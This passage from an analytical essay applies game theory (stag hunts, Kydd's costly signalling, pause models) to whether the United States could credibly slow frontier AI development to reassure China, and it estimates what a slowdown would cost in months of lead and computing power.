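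2t − L(1 − t) ≥ t, which simplifies to t ≥ L/(1 + L).

If L is 1, the government must think there is at least a 50% chance that its rival is fearful. If L is 9, the minimum is 90%. The 7/8 threshold in the earlier example comes from an L of 7. In this formula, trust means the restrained government's trust in its rival, which it does not directly raise by proving its own sincerity.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2024), in *Mistrust, misperception, and misunderstanding*, analyse a general version of this game and explain why mutual restraint requires trust on both sides. If Chinese officials know that the American government is fearful, but the Americans strongly suspect that China is ambitious, the Americans will race. The Chinese government will foresee this and race too, even if it is fearful and would have matched a pause. Enough trust on both sides makes mutual restraint possible, but each side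 will still race if it expects the other to.

The threshold falls if one government moves first and the other can see its choice. When both choose at once, a government might score 1 by racing while a fearful rival holds back. If it moves first and races, a fearful rival will race too, and both score 0. Holding back first is therefore worthwhile when 2t − L(1 − t) ≥ 0, or t ≥ L/(2 + L).

Acemoglu and Wolitzky also allow for the chance that the second government mistakes restraint for racing. The table gives their result in the scores used here.

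| Loss from being exploited, L | Trust needed if both choose at once | If one visibly holds back first | If there is a 10% chance of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

Going first helps most when the loss, L, is small. When L is 9, a one-in-ten chance of being misread removes the whole benefit. The calculation assumes that the government that goes first cannot change course after seeing its rival's reply, so it loses the full L if the rival is ambitious.

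A rival may also leave an opening unused because it is not trying to win the same race. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. If so, an American sprint could provoke China to start racing. However, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, plans to pursue superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. One company's plan does not establish what the Chinese government wants, but a government that seems uninterested now might become interested once its rival stopped.

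### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual case for racing, taken seriously, is a reason to avoid a race. They call the situation a trust dilemma, which is another name for a stag hunt. They grant the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, and draw out what follows:

1. The first state to build superintelligence will gain a decisive military advantage over every other state.
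2. Governments understand this, act rationally and put the survival of their states first.
3. A rival will therefore see one state's project as a threat to its existence, and may attack or sabotage it before it is finished.
4. An AI system able to defeat the world's armies would be the worst kind to lose control of, and the rapid progress needed to produce it would leave little time to work out how to control it.
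5. Even if the system obeyed its makers, the few people in charge of it would gain enormous power over their own country, which could end its democracy.
6. Each government should therefore prefer that nobody builds superintelligence to building it alone, and should race only if it expects others to.

The first step holds only if superintelligence arrives in a sudden leap, since otherwise other states could keep up, and only if it can defeat nuclear deterrence. Fearon doubts the second condition, because states could take countermeasures that even superintelligence would struggle to overcome. His doubt doesn't strengthen the case for racing, because it also implies that winning the race would bring a smaller advantage.

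On the third step, Katzke and Futerman consider three ways a state might race without provoking an attack. Its rivals might not realise what was at stake, but then it would have no rival to race against. It might hide the project, but data centres and supply chains are hard to hide. Or its rivals might think they could win, in which case the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that war would follow. They find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless, though they think the danger would rise if an AI system were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

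The sixth step determines how much trust a government needs to hold back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each country scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it scores 2 and its restrained rival scores 0. (The numbers in their printed table fit their description only if the column player's score is read first.) With these scores, holding back is the better choice whenever t is above 1/9, so a government could hold back even while believing that its rival was very probably ambitious.

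Another example in the same paper leads to the opposite conclusion. The United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States does not, and it regards a Chinese superintelligence as no better than an uncontrolled one. It therefore chooses to build. It would hold back only if it put the chance of China building below 10%, which means trust above 0.9.

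The two answers differ because the first example treats being exploited as only one point worse than a mutual race, while the second treats it as being as bad as the end of humanity. Katzke and Futerman consider the second example incomplete because it leaves out war and the concentration of power at home. If those risks raised the total chance of disaster from building to 40%, trust above 0.6 would be enough to justify restraint. Under the example's assumptions, a government that sees a chance p of disaster from building needs trust above 1 − p.

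The argument fails for a government that doubts the danger. By the same formula, if p is 1%, the government must be 99% sure that its rival will hold back. If p is zero and it wants the military advantage, it sees the situation as a prisoner's dilemma and won't hold back however much it trusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman can reply that such a government is inconsistent, since it expects AI powerful enough to defeat every army but expects no trouble controlling it. They may be right, but that may not change what the government does. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, which makes them less likely to start a war over it but also less likely to fear it.

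### When a pause serves a state's own interest

Katzke and Futerman leave the danger of losing control as an open question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, makes it the central variable in a model and asks how bad a loss of control would have to be before a selfish state would pause. The same group explains the model informally in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from KU Leuven's Chair Ethics and AI. The essay argues that the case against a pause rests on the unstated assumption that losing control would harm a state less than supremacy would benefit it. Since an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten its developer too, a state that won the race might only be the first to face the danger.

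In the model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both, and a state that wins after pausing has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing if W is 1. Both states lose C if there is a catastrophe. Racing makes a state more likely to win, but the effect is smaller when technological uncertainty, σ, is high.

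Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. When the rival pauses, a state should pause too if

C ≥ (W/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))q − 1.

When the rival races, a state should pause alone if

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15)(e^(0.15/σ) − 1)q − 1.

The table gives these thresholds for two evenly matched states, so q is 0.5.

| Assumptions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
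|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | C at least 1.6 | C at least 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7), low uncertainty | C at least 0.8 | C at least 5.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | C at least 0.8 | C at least 2.2 |

In the first row, a state will race whatever its rival does if it thinks a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. If it thinks a catastrophe would be more than 8.9 times as bad, it will pause whatever its rival does. Between the two, it wants to do the same as its rival, as in the stag hunt. A pause therefore serves a state's own interest when the state greatly fears a loss of control, when winning brings a smaller advantage, or when the state is unsure that it would win by racing.

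When states are unequal, one can end up exploiting the other, an outcome that Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning if both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. Under the formulas, the leader should pause alone once C is about 1, while the follower should keep racing against a paused leader until C is about 3.7. If C is 2, the leader pauses and the follower races. Pausing lowers the leader's chance of winning from 90% to 67%, but it also lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15% to 5%. The leader prefers this outcome even though it knows that its rival will exploit the pause.

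Pausing in this model is closer to developing AI carefully than to stopping, and racing is closer to developing it carelessly. If both states pause, one of them still wins, safely, and a state that pauses against an evenly matched racing rival still has an 18% chance of winning. A real halt would give up more, so a state would need a greater fear to accept it. The model also uses the same 15% for the danger of racing and the size of its speed advantage, which excludes the fast and mostly safe race that an optimist expects.

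Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Such models show that enough fear can change the incentives to race, but they cannot show that governments are that afraid. Roussel and colleagues point to open letters, polls and new safety institutes as signs that the perceived cost is rising, but concede that current investment suggests the major powers still expect to benefit from racing.

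The model also gives both states the same C, but Roussel and colleagues note that real governments could hold different beliefs. If they do, one state could exploit the other's pause. For example, if the United States and China were the evenly matched states in the first row of the table, and the United States put C at 10 while China put it at 1, the United States would pause whatever China did, and China would race whatever the United States did. Proof that the American fear was sincere would not change China's choice. But a pause could also raise China's own estimate of the danger, as in the earlier example, and that might change its choice.

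## How large the first step should be

A government that decides to hold back must also decide by how much. Offensive realists, political scientists who think great powers must assume the worst about each other, argue that no amount of restraint is both safe and convincing.

Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out the reasoning in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*. Restraint exposes an honest state to exploitation as much as a dishonest one. If exploitation is likely and would do great harm, even an honest state will refuse to hold back. If exploitation is difficult or unlikely, a hostile state can hold back too and wait for a better moment. Critics of reassurance call this the "Goldilocks problem" because the step is either too dangerous for anyone to take or too safe to prove anything.

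Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, considered whether a state can show peaceful intentions through its choice of weapons. If defence is easier than attack, an honest state might safely give up its offensive weapons, but this would reveal little because every state would then prefer defensive ones. The honest state would have to make large concessions to stand out. Montgomery found only one favourable case, in which offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and neither has the advantage. AI development is far from that case, because research that makes a model better at defending computer networks usually makes it better at attacking them too.

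*Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a 2015 International Security policy brief by the political scientist Sebastian Rosato, applies the argument to the two countries. Rosato wrote that great powers have rarely made significant arms cuts and are unlikely to do so, because the cuts may leave them vulnerable and suggest weak resolve. The historical record shows that large cuts are unattractive. It provides less evidence on whether a moderate cut would persuade anyone, since states have seldom tried.

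Yoder adds that an arms agreement is a credible signal only if its terms favour the receiver, because a hostile state would also be willing to sign an equal one. By that standard, an equal slowdown in 2026 would have shown little about American motives. A slowdown that favoured the rival would have shown more, but it would have left the United States more exposed.

### A smaller round before the main one

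Kydd's *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000) showed that trustworthy states can reassure each other if they are willing to take greater risks for mutual cooperation than untrustworthy states are. Both kinds of state suffer if a rival exploits them. But an untrustworthy state that cooperates also gives up its chance to exploit the rival, so it should refuse some risks that a trustworthy state would accept.

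Kydd modeled this as a two-round game. In each round, both governments choose at the same time, and they see each other's first choice before making the second. The second round is the main decision, such as whether to halt frontier training for a year. The first round is the same choice with lower stakes. The size of the first step, α, is the ratio of the first round's stakes to the second's.

The scores that Yoder and Haynes use match those in the earlier stag hunt and prisoner's dilemma, with the loss from being exploited, L, set at 1. These are the scores in the first round:

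| First round | Fearful government | Ambitious government |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 2α | α |
| It races while its rival holds back | α | 2α |
| Both race | 0 | 0 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −α | −α |

The second-round scores are the same without the α. If there were only one round, a fearful government would hold back only if its trust, t, was at least one half. Suppose t is below one half, and both sides expect fearful governments to hold back in the first round and ambitious ones to race. After the first round, each government will know what kind of rival it has. Two fearful governments will hold back in the second round, and any other pair will race. This pattern can last only if neither kind of government would gain by behaving like the other.

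1. A fearful government that holds back meets a fearful rival with probability t, and scores 2α in the first round and 2 in the second. Otherwise it loses α, and then both sides race for 0. It can expect t(2α + 2) − α(1 − t).
2. If it races instead, it scores α against a fearful rival. That rival then mistakes it for an ambitious government and races in the second round. It can expect only αt.
3. Holding back is at least as good when 2αt + 2t − α + αt ≥ αt. This simplifies to α(1 − 2t) ≤ 2t, or α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).
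4. An ambitious government that races in the first round can expect 2αt, and nothing in the second because its rival now knows what it is.
5. If it pretends to be fearful, it scores α against a fearful rival and then 2 by racing while that rival trusts it. Against an ambitious rival it loses α. It can expect t(α + 2) − α(1 − t).
6. It will not pretend if 2αt ≥ 2αt + 2t − α, or α ≥ 2t.

The first step therefore separates the two kinds of government when

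2t ≤ α ≤ 2t/(1 − 2t).

For example, suppose t is 0.2 and α is 0.5. A fearful government can expect 0.2 from holding back in the first round and 0.1 from racing, so it does better by holding back. An ambitious government can expect 0.1 from holding back and 0.2 from racing, so it does better by racing.

The table gives the workable sizes for the first step at different levels of trust. The last column converts them into months, assuming the main decision is a 12-month halt and every month is worth the same.

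| Trust, t | Smallest step that works | Largest step that works | Length of a first halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 9.6 to 48 months |
| 0.3 | 0.60 | 1.50 | 7.2 to 18 months |
| 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 4.8 to 8 months |
| 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 2.4 to 3 months |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.2 to 1.3 months |

As long as t is above zero, the largest workable step is bigger than the smallest, because the smallest is 2t and the largest is 2t divided by a number below 1. So with these scores, it is false that every step is either too small or too large. Kydd therefore concluded that security-seeking states could cooperate "no matter how mistrustful they are to begin with".

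But the range narrows quickly as t falls. At t = 0.3, the largest workable step is two and a half times the smallest. At t = 0.1, it is only a quarter larger, and at t = 0.05 the government would have to choose the length of its halt to within about four days. Offensive realists could reasonably reply that no government can plan so precisely. Yoder and Haynes also found that even laboratory players who knew the exact numbers cooperated less when trust was low.

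### Steps outside the range

If trust is below one half and the step is too large, fearful governments refuse it and everyone races. If the step is too small, fearful governments hold back, but ambitious ones sometimes do too, in the hope of a larger prize in the second round, so holding back is only partial evidence of fear. At t = 0.3, seeing a rival hold back raises trust to one half or more as long as ambitious governments hold back less than about 43% of the time.

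Governments that trust each other more run a different risk. Above t = 0.5, a fearful government would hold back in the main round even without a first step. An ambitious rival can exploit this by joining in a small first round and racing in the second. At t = 0.6, it will do so unless the first step is at least 1.2 times as large as the main decision. Two fairly friendly governments might therefore both keep to a short joint pause without learning what the other will do when more is at stake.

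When trust is below one third, a fearful government expects to lose points in the first round, so it prefers the smallest step that will expose an ambitious rival. At t = 0.2, its expected total is 0.24 points with a step of 0.40 and 0.13 with a step of 0.67. However, choosing the smallest such step leaves the government no margin for error.

The two governments may also need steps of different sizes. The more an ambitious government trusts its rival to be fearful, the more it expects to gain by deceiving it, so the more trusting side needs a larger step to prove itself. Suppose t is 0.3 for one government and 0.1 for the other. The first needs a step of at least 0.60, while the second will refuse any above 0.25. An equal exchange therefore could not separate fearful governments from ambitious ones on both sides, although diplomats would find it easiest to defend at home.

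Finally, a first step of the right size does not guarantee cooperation. If each government expects the other to race in both rounds whatever it sees, racing is the best reply for every value of α. Kydd dismissed that outcome as unrealistic for governments that trust each other enough to gain from cooperating. This may be too optimistic about officials who have spent years preparing for a race.

### When exploitation is worse

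The scores above treat exploitation as only one point worse than a mutual race. If the loss is L for both kinds of government, the same steps give

2t/(L(1 − t) + t) ≤ α ≤ 2t/(L(1 − t) − t).

The upper limit applies when t is below L/(1 + L), the trust needed to hold back without a first step. These are the workable sizes at t = 0.3:

| Loss from being exploited, L | Smallest step | Largest step |
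|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.92 | 12.00 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| 7 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Montgomery was right that safer conditions call for larger concessions, because the smallest useful step grows as L falls. But the largest acceptable step grows much faster, which gives a government far more room to choose. The bottom row is closer to Bessent's view of a Chinese lead. Anyone who shares that view and has little trust in China could accept only a tiny first step, and would have to judge its size almost perfectly.

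The formula gives a better result for the government described earlier whose trust of 0.8 fell just short of the 7/8 it needed. With L at 7, any first step between 0.73 and 2.67 would separate the two kinds, and the government could then hold back in the main round with confidence. A first step is therefore most useful to governments that already trust each other a good deal, but not quite enough to hold back without one.

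The result that some size of step always works also assumes that L is the same for both kinds of government. With AI it may not be, because a fearful government also dreads an accident in its rival's laboratories. If the fearful government's loss is larger by more than 2t/(1 − t), there is no step that only a fearful government would take. At t = 0.2 this limit is 0.5, so if an ambitious government loses 1 from being exploited and a fearful one loses 1.5, the smallest and largest workable steps are both 0.40. But an ambitious government might mind losing its lead more than a fearful one would, which would widen the range of workable steps.

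### What AI may change

In Kydd's game, both sides know how much is at stake in each round. Real governments can estimate how much they would lose from a three-month halt, but the value of the main decision depends on what AI will be able to do when they make it. Suppose a government with t = 0.1 chooses a step of 0.22, and the main decision turns out to be worth twice what it thought. The true size of the step is then 0.11, and an ambitious rival that had foreseen this would have copied it. At t = 0.3, a step of 1.3 would work despite the same mistake, because its true size, 0.65, is still within the range.

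Each side must also estimate trust correctly, because a step of 0.5 works only if t is between 1/6 and 1/4. Governments don't publish such probabilities, and many officials would struggle to state their own.

The model also assumes that a government exploited in the first round faces the second round on the same terms as before. Yoder argues that models of reassurance often rely on assumptions like this, which make credible signals look easier to send than they are. A government that loses an AI lead in the first round could still be behind in the second. Suppose a government that held back while its rival raced loses a further D points in the second round because it starts from behind. In both limits, 2t then becomes 2t − D(1 − t). At t = 0.2, the range of steps that work is 0.40 to 0.67 if D is zero and 0.16 to 0.27 if D is 0.3, and no step works if D is 0.5.

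Here D stays the same however small the first step is. If the later loss shrank in proportion to the step, it would have the same effect as a larger L in the first round, and some small step would still work. Which case applies to AI depends on timing. While both countries are years from any decisive system, a month's halt probably does damage in proportion to its length. If AI systems are about to take over most AI research, a month might decide which country reaches that point first, and a government could not make the danger negligible by shortening the halt to three weeks. Small first steps are therefore a better plan early in a race than late in it.

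### Going first

The game also assumes that both governments take the first step at the same time, but one would more likely announce a halt and the other consider it before responding. Suppose the United States halts first. If the halt is convincing, an ambitious Chinese government knows that the American government is fearful. Its t is then 1, and by step 6 it will copy any first step smaller than 2. Washington would therefore learn very little from China's matching halt unless the first step was twice as large as the main decision.

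Acemoglu and Wolitzky showed that a visible first move lowers the trust needed for a single decision, but when a bigger decision follows, it also makes it easier for the rival to fake cooperation. A government that wants to learn about its rival as well as reassure it therefore has some reason to arrange simultaneous halts, even if it would be willing to go first.

One government could instead take the first step without expecting a response until the main round. In Kydd's scores this cannot work, for the reason Patell and Guest gave against sunk costs. An ambitious government and a fearful one both lose α for certain, but the ambitious one gains more from being believed. It can then expect 2t in the main round, while the fearful one can expect only 3t − 1.

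As with the pauses considered earlier, a one-sided first step can work if it hurts an ambitious government more than a fearful one. Suppose a fearful government loses 0.2 points for each month it halts, an ambitious one loses 0.4, and t is 0.8. Being believed gains the fearful government 1.4 points and the ambitious one 1.6, so a halt of between four and seven months separates them, because only the fearful government would gain overall. The government that goes first must also have trust of at least one half, because it learns nothing about its rival from a round in which the rival would race regardless. The side with more trust should therefore go first.

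Relations between the United States and South Korea followed this pattern after a military coup in Seoul in May 1961. American officials distrusted the coup's leader, Park Chung-hee, who once had communist ties, and they withheld recognition and support. Park's government expected American help if it could prove itself. It suppressed communists and pushed through economic reforms, which it wanted for its own reasons. By October the American ambassador was reporting good prospects, and President Kennedy received Park at the White House before the end of the year. Park was a client seeking a patron, though, and the United States had little to gain by exploiting South Korea's restraint.

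An honest government would lose little by taking Park's measures, because their value depended mostly on its own aims and hardly at all on the American response. In Kydd's own case, the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev had already released dissidents and loosened censorship before signing the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, and the West could do little to exploit either step. Accounts of the case usually focus instead on arms treaties and military withdrawals that an expansionist leader would have refused.

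A limit on AI is partly like an arms cut, because how much of its lead a country loses depends on what the rival does, and partly like a domestic reform, because the country's own laboratories become less dangerous whatever happens abroad. Suppose the first step brings a safety gain that a fearful government values at 0.4α and an ambitious one ignores. In the game with simultaneous steps and t = 0.1, the upper limit on the step then rises from 0.25 to 0.50, while the lower limit stays at 0.20. If the fearful government values the extra safety at 0.8α or more, it will accept a step of any size. A government with little trust in its rival could therefore start with whatever it would most like to stop for its own safety, such as a type of experiment that its scientists consider reckless. The step must also be one that an ambitious government would dislike, or it won't help the rival tell the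 two kinds of government apart.

### What a failed first step leaves behind

*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) studies one-sided reassurance between groups that meet repeatedly. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of the other. A group is either "normal", with preferences like those of a fearful government, or "bad", meaning it always fights. Each person enters old age with only one, possibly mistaken, memory of the other group's behaviour. Before the two choose between peace and conflict, the older person can pay to send the younger a private message of reassurance, and the younger does not have to reply.

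Mutual peace is worth 1 to each normal player and mutual conflict is worth 0. Only a normal group can respond to the message, and the sender gains at most 1 if it does. A sender who thinks there is a 60% chance that the other group is bad will therefore give up at most 0.4 to send the message. At a 90% chance, the limit is 0.1. As in Kydd's game, a sender with less trust is willing to send only a weaker signal.

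If a costly message leaks in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model, everybody later learns whether peace followed. If it did, both groups may expect peace from then on, which makes peace the best choice for normal groups. If it didn't, they may expect conflict, and nobody will risk being the only one to choose peace. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov call these outcomes a peace trap and a conflict trap. For a range of message costs, both are possible even if leaks are rare. They recommend public pledges where audiences will build on a single success, and private channels elsewhere.

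A government could tell a rival about its fears privately, but it could hardly keep a halt in AI research secret, because thousands of employees would know and investors would notice. If China kept racing during an American halt, American politicians would probably cite it for years as proof that restraint had been tried and had failed. That conclusion would be too strong, since fearful governments may race too.

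Suppose the American government began with t = 0.2 and thought that half of all fearful governments would refuse a step of that size. If its rival then raced, it should lower t to 0.11, not to zero. A second attempt could still work with a step between about 0.22 and 0.29, which is roughly half the size of a suitable first step and leaves much less room for error.

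## How much of its lead a state can give up

Whether a country can withstand a failed first step depends on how far ahead it started. Analysts measure the American lead over China by how many months Chinese models trail American ones and by how much computing power each country has.

Most recent estimates of the US lead over China that are given in months fall between four and nine. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind the frontier. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Dan Wang put the lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency.

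The gap may be narrower in hacking. The UK's AI Security Institute found that Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched American companies' closed models from four to seven months earlier (Import AI, 2026). Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported a gap of six to seven months on a similar comparison in *The Epoch Brief*. American and British testers put Kimi K3, China's strongest model in July, about six months behind, but CAISI warned that the estimate was based on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

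Other measures make the two countries look almost level. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March 2026 Anthropic had 1,503 points and the Chinese company Alibaba had 1,449, so voters would prefer Anthropic's answer only about 58% of the time. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. But ordinary users mostly ask questions that both models can answer. A government worried about AI that does research or breaks into computer networks should care more about hard tasks, where the lag in months is clearer. Even there, estimates of the lag may be too low, because testers usually compare released models, and American companies may hold back better ones.

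The lead in computing power is much larger. Parrack puts it at about nine to one and Wang at seven to one. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that 72% of the world's AI computing power had gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10% to China. They counted chips by location, so China's share leaves out those that Chinese companies use abroad. According to the White House, Kimi K3's maker trained it on banned American chips in Thailand.

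### A formula for the remaining lead

Suppose a government slows its companies to a share s of their full speed for T months, while its rival continues at what would have been the leader's full speed. The leader then loses 1 − s months of its lead every month, so

remaining lead = old lead − (1 − s) × T

A country that is eight months ahead and develops AI at half speed for 12 months loses six months of its lead and has two left. A complete halt would lose the same amount in six months.

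| Lead at the start | After 12 months at three-quarters speed | After a four-month halt | After 12 months at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| 6 months | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 8 months | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The true lead is somewhere between four and nine months, so a year at half speed could leave the United States between two months behind and three months ahead. A government that could not tolerate falling behind would have to plan for the low estimate of four months, which allows much less slowing than the average estimate does.

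The formula also treats every month as equally valuable, which may be wrong. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the length of task that models can complete is doubling about every 3.6 months. METR measures length by how long a skilled person would take, mostly on software tasks. At that rate, a model eight months ahead can handle tasks about 4.7 times as long as its rival can, and a model two months ahead only about 1.5 times as long. If the doubling took seven months, a model eight months ahead could handle tasks only about 2.2 times as long. A state therefore gives up more capability with each month of delay when progress is faster.

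Progress may also speed up while the leader holds back. Suppose the United States runs at half its top speed for a year, and both countries' top speeds double after six months because AI has taken over more of the research. Counted in months at the old speed, the United States makes 3 + 6 = 9 months of progress and China makes 6 + 12 = 18. The American lead of eight months becomes a one-month deficit, not the two-month lead the formula predicted. But the country with the better AI should reach the speed-up first. If only the American top speed doubled, the United States would still be five months ahead at the end of the year.

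### A follower that copies

Chinese companies make some of their progress by copying. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, describes distillation, in which a company sends a rival's model hundreds of thousands or millions of queries and trains its own model on the answers. American companies and the White House accuse Chinese firms of doing this on a massive scale. The Chinese model Kimi K3 often identifies itself as Claude, Anthropic's model, when users ask its name. McGuire concludes that China is using every available means to stay only six to eight months behind the United States, and that this makes it more dependent on American technology.

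A follower that copies the leader slows down when the leader does, as in Gan's model. Let c be the share of the follower's progress that comes from copying. If the leader slows to a share s of its speed for T months, the follower slows to 1 − c(1 − s) of its own, and the lead shrinks by (1 − s)(1 − c)T months. Gan's follower took 12 months to close a six-month gap, and its average c was one half. With that value, a year at half speed would reduce an eight-month lead to five months, compared with two months if the follower did no copying.

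Chinese companies would not slow immediately, though, because they would still have eight months of American progress to copy. Their progress would slow mainly as the gap closed. Distillation also works only on models that a company has released. If the United States slowed its research but kept selling access to its newest models, Chinese companies could keep learning from them.

### The argument that pacing is affordable

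Parrack, writing for the research organisation Forethought in October 2026, argues that the United States can risk pacing frontier research because its real advantage is several years' lead in computing power, not a few months' lead in models. Lennart Heim made a similar case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), comparing AI systems to employees whose number depends on how much computing power a country has to run them.

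The advantage between individual companies is smaller than nine to one. Parrack puts a leading American lab's computing power at about 3.5 times that of its Chinese counterpart. Running more experiments at once does not speed up research in proportion, so Parrack estimates that the American lab would do research about 1.9 times as fast if both sides' AI were equally capable. This is close to a square-root rule, under which four times the computing power doubles the speed.

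On that rule, the American lab could match its counterpart's research speed with 29% of its computing power. With 57%, it could do research 1.4 times as fast as its counterpart and use the rest for safety and security. A cap on research computing would also slow a lab by a smaller proportion than it cut computing power. Halving the computing power would leave research at 71% of full speed, so a year under the cap would use up 3.5 months of the lead. To halve research speed, a government would have to cut research computing by three quarters.

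Parrack adds that the United States would keep its advantage in using AI. If China spent half its computing power on research and one American project matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left to China's half unit, or 17 times as much. If three American companies each matched China's research, it would have 15 times as much. Some of the AI systems running on that remaining computing power could protect American networks against Chinese attacks.

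A company that paces itself might also win back some of the time it gives up. Parrack points out that OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A racing company that lost two months a year to accidents would average 83% of full speed, and a company running at 90% without accidents would overtake it.

Time spent on security could have a similar effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance that China steals the latest American models within a year, which would wipe out the lead, and that slowing down gives companies time to reduce the chance to 10%. Racing then leaves an expected lead of 0.75 × 8 = 6 months. A year at 90% speed leaves slightly more, 0.9 × 6.8 = 6.1 months, but a year at half speed leaves only 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 months. Better security could therefore make up for a mild slowdown, but nowhere near a deep one.

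The 1.9 figure is hard to reconcile with the history of the race. If American labs did research 1.9 times as fast as Chinese ones, their lead should grow by almost 11 months a year, but it has stayed near seven months on average since 2023. Perhaps the advantage will appear only once AI does more of the research, the situation Parrack has in mind. Or China may be making up the difference by copying, in which case a large advantage in computing power will not protect the American lead until companies can stop the copying.

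The figure also depends on how China organises its research. Parrack considers a case in which China pools its computing power and the United States can't. If the leading Chinese lab has a third of its country's computing power and Beijing gives it the rest, the American lab's advantage in computing power falls from 3.5 times to about 1.2, and its research is only 1.1 times as fast as the Chinese lab's. A pooled project would be difficult to run, but if the United States slowed down, Beijing would have time to set one up and a better chance of winning with it.

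### The price of ordinary safety rules

Scott Alexander's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, published in Astral Codex Ten, gives a far smaller estimate of what safety costs because it covers far milder measures. The bills it discusses would require the largest companies to disclose their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, and test whether their models could help with attacks on infrastructure or with biological weapons.

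Alexander started with the annual budgets of two nonprofits that run such tests, about $5 million for METR and $15 million for Apollo Research, and allowed $25 million for a company to do the same work, which is a thousandth of a $25 billion training run. People at AI companies said that complexity, staff and delay would raise the figure to about 1%, and Alexander allowed another 1% for outside audits and for chips that report their location. An American company that could have trained a model ten times as large as China's best could then train one 9.8 times as large.

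Alexander also equates a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. On that scale, a 2% increase in costs uses up three to six days of the lead, while a year at half speed uses up six months. His estimate is a good reply to people who say that testing and disclosure would make the United States lose the race to China, but it does not apply to a slowdown. Alexander does allow that ten rules that each added 10% to costs would halve the American advantage.

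### Cheap restraint is weaker evidence

A 2% cost would matter little to an ambitious government, and a mild slowdown that prevented accidents and theft would improve its chances of winning, so neither would be evidence of fear. If Parrack's argument is correct, an ambitious American government has a reason to pace its AI development.

A limit that sacrifices little each month can still be informative if it lasts long enough. In the earlier example, an ambitious government lost 3 points a month, a fearful one lost 1, and a pause of three to six months separated them. If a large advantage in computing power cut both losses to a third, the pause would have to last nine to 18 months to separate them. But the advantage might reduce the ambitious government's loss by more than the fearful one's, since the ambitious government cares most about staying ahead. If it lost 1 point a month and the fearful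 government lost 0.8, no length of pause would separate them.

A president who wanted to pace would therefore have to make two conflicting arguments to audiences who hear the same speeches. Voters would want to hear that pacing sacrificed almost nothing, while Chinese officials would be persuaded only by a large sacrifice. If those officials take the American debate at face value, opponents who call a slowdown ruinous strengthen the signal, and supporters who call the sacrifice manageable weaken it.

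Measures that give up little of a state's lead might still help in another way. Alexander suggests that American safety rules could strengthen the position of Chinese officials who already favour safety and are arguing with colleagues about whether China can accept the drawbacks. The rules would support their case even if nobody in Beijing learned anything about American motives.

### Nuclear cuts and the sufficient deterrent

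Opponents of a slowdown often compare it to a nuclear freeze. In *The AI danger that matters most?* (Thiessen, 2026), Chris Brose, president of the defence company Anduril, argues that falling behind in AI would be worse than falling behind in nuclear missiles. If the Soviet Union pulled ahead in missiles, the United States could catch up by building more. If better AI builds better AI, the country that is behind may never catch up, because its rival improves faster.

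A better reason to think nuclear cuts are safer is that a country that wants only to deter an attack needs enough warheads to survive a first strike and retaliate. Beyond that number, the rival's total matters much less. The United States cut its stockpile from about 31,000 warheads in 1967 to fewer than 4,000 by 2023 and kept its deterrent throughout.

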